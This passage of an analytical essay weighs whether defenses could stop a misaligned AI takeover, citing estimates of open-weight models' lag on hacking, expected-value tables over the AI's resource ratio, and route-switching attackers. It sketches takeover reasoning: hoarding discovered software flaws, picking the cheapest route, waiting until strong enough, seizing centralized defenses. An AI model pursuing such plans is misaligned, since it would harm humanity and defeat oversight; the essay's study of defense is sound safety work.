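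| 1 year | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |

With monthly doubling, a cost ratio of 30 would stop an attacker with a 3-month lead but not one with a 6-month lead, assuming both sides commit the same share of what they have. With yearly doubling, a ratio of 3 would stop either. Kokotajlo's concern about six months makes most sense for a period of extremely fast progress, like the one *AI 2027* describes.

The lag people can measure today is between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, Lee and Barry (2026) found that the best open-weight model at hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, did about as well as the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a general index of AI ability and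 found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only 93 days behind on December 3. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Estimates of how far open models lag depend a good deal on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of 4 to 6 months when the test questions are public but 8 to 10 months when they are private. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind on hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The lag was shorter on individual tasks than on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long series of steps by itself. The networks had no active defenders, so the results provide little evidence of how the models would do against a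 security team that fought back.

These numbers don't measure the gap between a misaligned AI and its strongest opponent, though they may reassure someone who thinks a six-month lag is tolerable. That opponent might belong to another closed company, and the gap can then be much smaller. According to Stewart, models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied for the lead on Epoch's hacking index in October at 171 points, while GLM-5.3 had 160. The gap could also be larger than any of these figures, because a misaligned AI might attack before its developer had released it, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

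AISI also warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in closed models. A six-month lag during steady progress could become a much larger difference in ability if the leading AI began to improve itself quickly. These tests also don't show whether the model six months behind would be on humanity's side.

Defenders have so far had the lead in hacking. Anthropic at first gave its model Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these partners used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before criminals had anything similar. About five months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged that GLM-5.3 had comparable abilities and few useful safeguards. The head start of a few months clearly helped the defenders.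 A similar head start would presumably help a misaligned AI at least as much, because it could use the time to find thousands of flaws and tell nobody.

Finding a software flaw doesn't protect users until the fix reaches their computers. Mozilla publishes security fixes for its Firefox browser before users receive them. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe experiments in which GLM-5.3 used these fixes to identify the flaws and produce working attacks on six recent releases for about $1,000 each. Publishing the fixes therefore made attacks cheaper until users received them. Physical defenses take much longer to install than software updates, so the slow construction that makes Davidson hopeful would also delay the lamps and filters.

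Defenders may also go a long time without funding or building a defense, even when the technology for it exists. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI takeover for many years, asked in the discussion of Buterin's essay why nobody had already made an AI that could talk people out of psychosis brought on by chatbots.

### What defense is worth when the lead is unknown

Nobody has to know the attacker's lead to estimate whether defense is worthwhile. Suppose we think humanity may face an AI with anywhere from 1 to 1,000,000 times its resources, and every tenfold step is equally likely. A power ratio between 1 and 10 is then as likely as one between 10 and 100, or between 100,000 and 1,000,000. If both sides commit the same share, an AI has enough resources when its power ratio is at least as high as the cost ratio, so

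chance that the AI has enough = 1 − log₁₀(cost ratio) / 6.

The 6 is the number of tenfold steps in the range. At a cost ratio of 3 the chance is about 92 percent, and at 30 it is about 75 percent. Each further tenfold increase in the cost ratio lowers the chance by another 17 percentage points, until the ratio reaches a million.

The result depends heavily on what people believe about the AI, so the next table adds two other beliefs. In one, the best guess is a power ratio of 1,000, with about a two-thirds chance that it is between 100 and 10,000 (a bell curve on the same scale). In the other, the power ratio is certain to be between 10,000 and 1,000,000, with each tenfold range equally likely.

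| Cost ratio | Anywhere from 1 to 1,000,000 | Probably near 1,000 | Certainly above 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 99% | 100% |
| 30 | 75% | 94% | 100% |
| 300 | 59% | 70% | 100% |
| 3,000 | 42% | 32% | 100% |
| 30,000 | 25% | 7% | 76% |

Someone who holds the last belief should expect no benefit from raising the ratio from 3 to 30, or even to 3,000. In the middle column, the first tenfold improvement lowers the AI's chance by less than 6 points, the second by about 24 and the third by about 38. A modest defense program could therefore look like a waste of money even though a much larger one would be an excellent investment.

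Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a misaligned AI will ever attempt a takeover. In the first column, raising the ratio from 3 to 30 then lowers the chance of a successful takeover by a tenth of 17 percentage points, or about 1.7 points. If we value humanity's future at only ten years of the world's production, roughly $1,000 trillion, the improvement is worth about $17 trillion. These inputs are invented, and many people would put a far higher value on humanity's survival. But defense becomes worthless in this calculation only for people who are almost certain that the AI's lead will be enormous. Even a pessimist who is 90 percent sure that the AI would have more than 10,000 times humanity's resources, and who spreads the other 10 percent evenly over the four steps below that, should still value the improvement at about $2.5 trillion.

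This estimate could be too high for several reasons, the most important being that it assumes both sides commit the same share of their resources. If the AI commits everything and humanity only 1 percent, the cost ratio has to exceed 100 for defense to stop any AI in the first column, so raising it from 3 to 30 would stop none of them. An AI that is still growing might also wait until it is strong enough to overcome the defense.

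We can include skill in the same calculation by multiplying the power ratio by the AI's skill multiplier and estimating how large the product might be. This doesn't work if the AI knows a hidden route.

### Attackers that switch routes

Better defenses may raise the cost of one attack without raising the cost ratio by nearly as much. Suppose an AI has three ways to win, costing 10, 40 and 200 units. It will use the first. If people raise the cost of the first to 1,000, the AI will switch to the second, so the cost of winning rises only from 10 to 40.

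*A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense Defense Balance* illustrates this kind of limit with oil prices. If oil goes from $100 to $200 a barrel, a plastics manufacturer that can replace a barrel with $150 of vegetable oil will do so, and its cost rises by $50 rather than $100. Similarly, an attacker with a good substitute for the route being defended avoids most of the defense's effect. The limit also protects defenders. If a new technology halves the cost of the third route from 200 to 100, the AI still uses the first route, at 10, and the cost of winning doesn't change. This might partly explain why large changes in technology have often had less effect on war than people expected.

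How the defender divides its money therefore matters as much as how much it spends. Suppose each unit of defense makes one route two units more expensive:

| Defense spending | Cost of route 1 | Cost of route 2 | Cost of route 3 | Price of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 40 | 200 | 10 |
| 495 on route 1 | 1,000 | 40 | 200 | 40 |
| 15 on route 1 | 40 | 40 | 200 | 40 |
| 495 across all three | 413 | 413 | 413 | 413 |

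Spending 495 units on route 1 does no more good than spending the first 15. Spreading the same 495 units properly would raise the price of winning to about ten times as high as concentrating them would. If the AI's budget could be anything from 1 to 1,000,000 units, again with equal chances for each tenfold step, concentrating the money on route 1 would cut the AI's chance of affording a win from 83 to 73 percent, while spreading it would cut the chance to 56 percent. An analyst who looked only at route 1 would wrongly expect the concentrated plan to cut it to 50 percent. An unnoticed fourth route costing 60 units would cap the price of winning at 60, even with the better plan.

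Hardening one route of attack could even make another less risky for an attacker. The Course Correct, a newsletter that began a series in 2026 on misconceptions about the offense-defense balance, argues that the first misconception is that there is only one balance. It gives the example of a country that builds impenetrable walls against a neighbor's army. A second neighbor has secretly stockpiled a contagious biological weapon but has never used it, for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. The walls remove that danger, so defending against the first neighbor makes a far worse attack by the second more likely.

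The example is somewhat contrived, and the essay acknowledges that walls which let people through wouldn't have this effect. It also applies poorly to an AI, which was never at risk of infection. A closer parallel is Buterin's warning about surveillance and other centrally controlled defenses, which a powerful AI could capture and turn against the people who built them. In the table above, a central system that guarded route 1 perfectly but gave anyone who hacked it control of the army might reduce the cost of route 3 from 200 to 5. The price of winning would then fall from 10 to 5, despite the money spent on defense.

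The Course Correct tentatively suggests averaging the balances in different conflicts to judge whether a whole system favors defense. In its example, a compound balance of 3 with one neighbor and 0.02 with the other have a geometric mean of about a quarter. Such an average may be useful for describing the general danger of war, but it is misleading for a single attacker that can choose among several routes, because the attacker has to pay only for the cheapest one.

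For this reason Buterin prefers defenses that make everyone harder to hurt, and compares them to putting armor on sheep instead of hunting down all the wolves. Kokotajlo agrees where that is possible, but points out that societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, since giving everyone body armor isn't practical. For superintelligence, Kokotajlo thinks the best strategy is to make sure the most powerful AIs are trustworthy at every stage. The Course Correct similarly argues that people worried about catastrophes put too much faith in defensive technology and too little in institutions that investigate threats and stop them.

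Unlike hardening, stopping an AI from acquiring resources works against every route at once, including routes nobody knows about. Suppose an AI has 60 units of resources and faces the original three routes after people have raised the requirement for the first to 1,000. It can still use the second, which requires 40. If people find half of its hijacked computers and shut them down, it has 30 units left, too few for any of the three. Halving the resources of an AI with 60,000 units would still leave it with 30,000, far more than it needs, so this kind of defense has to come early.
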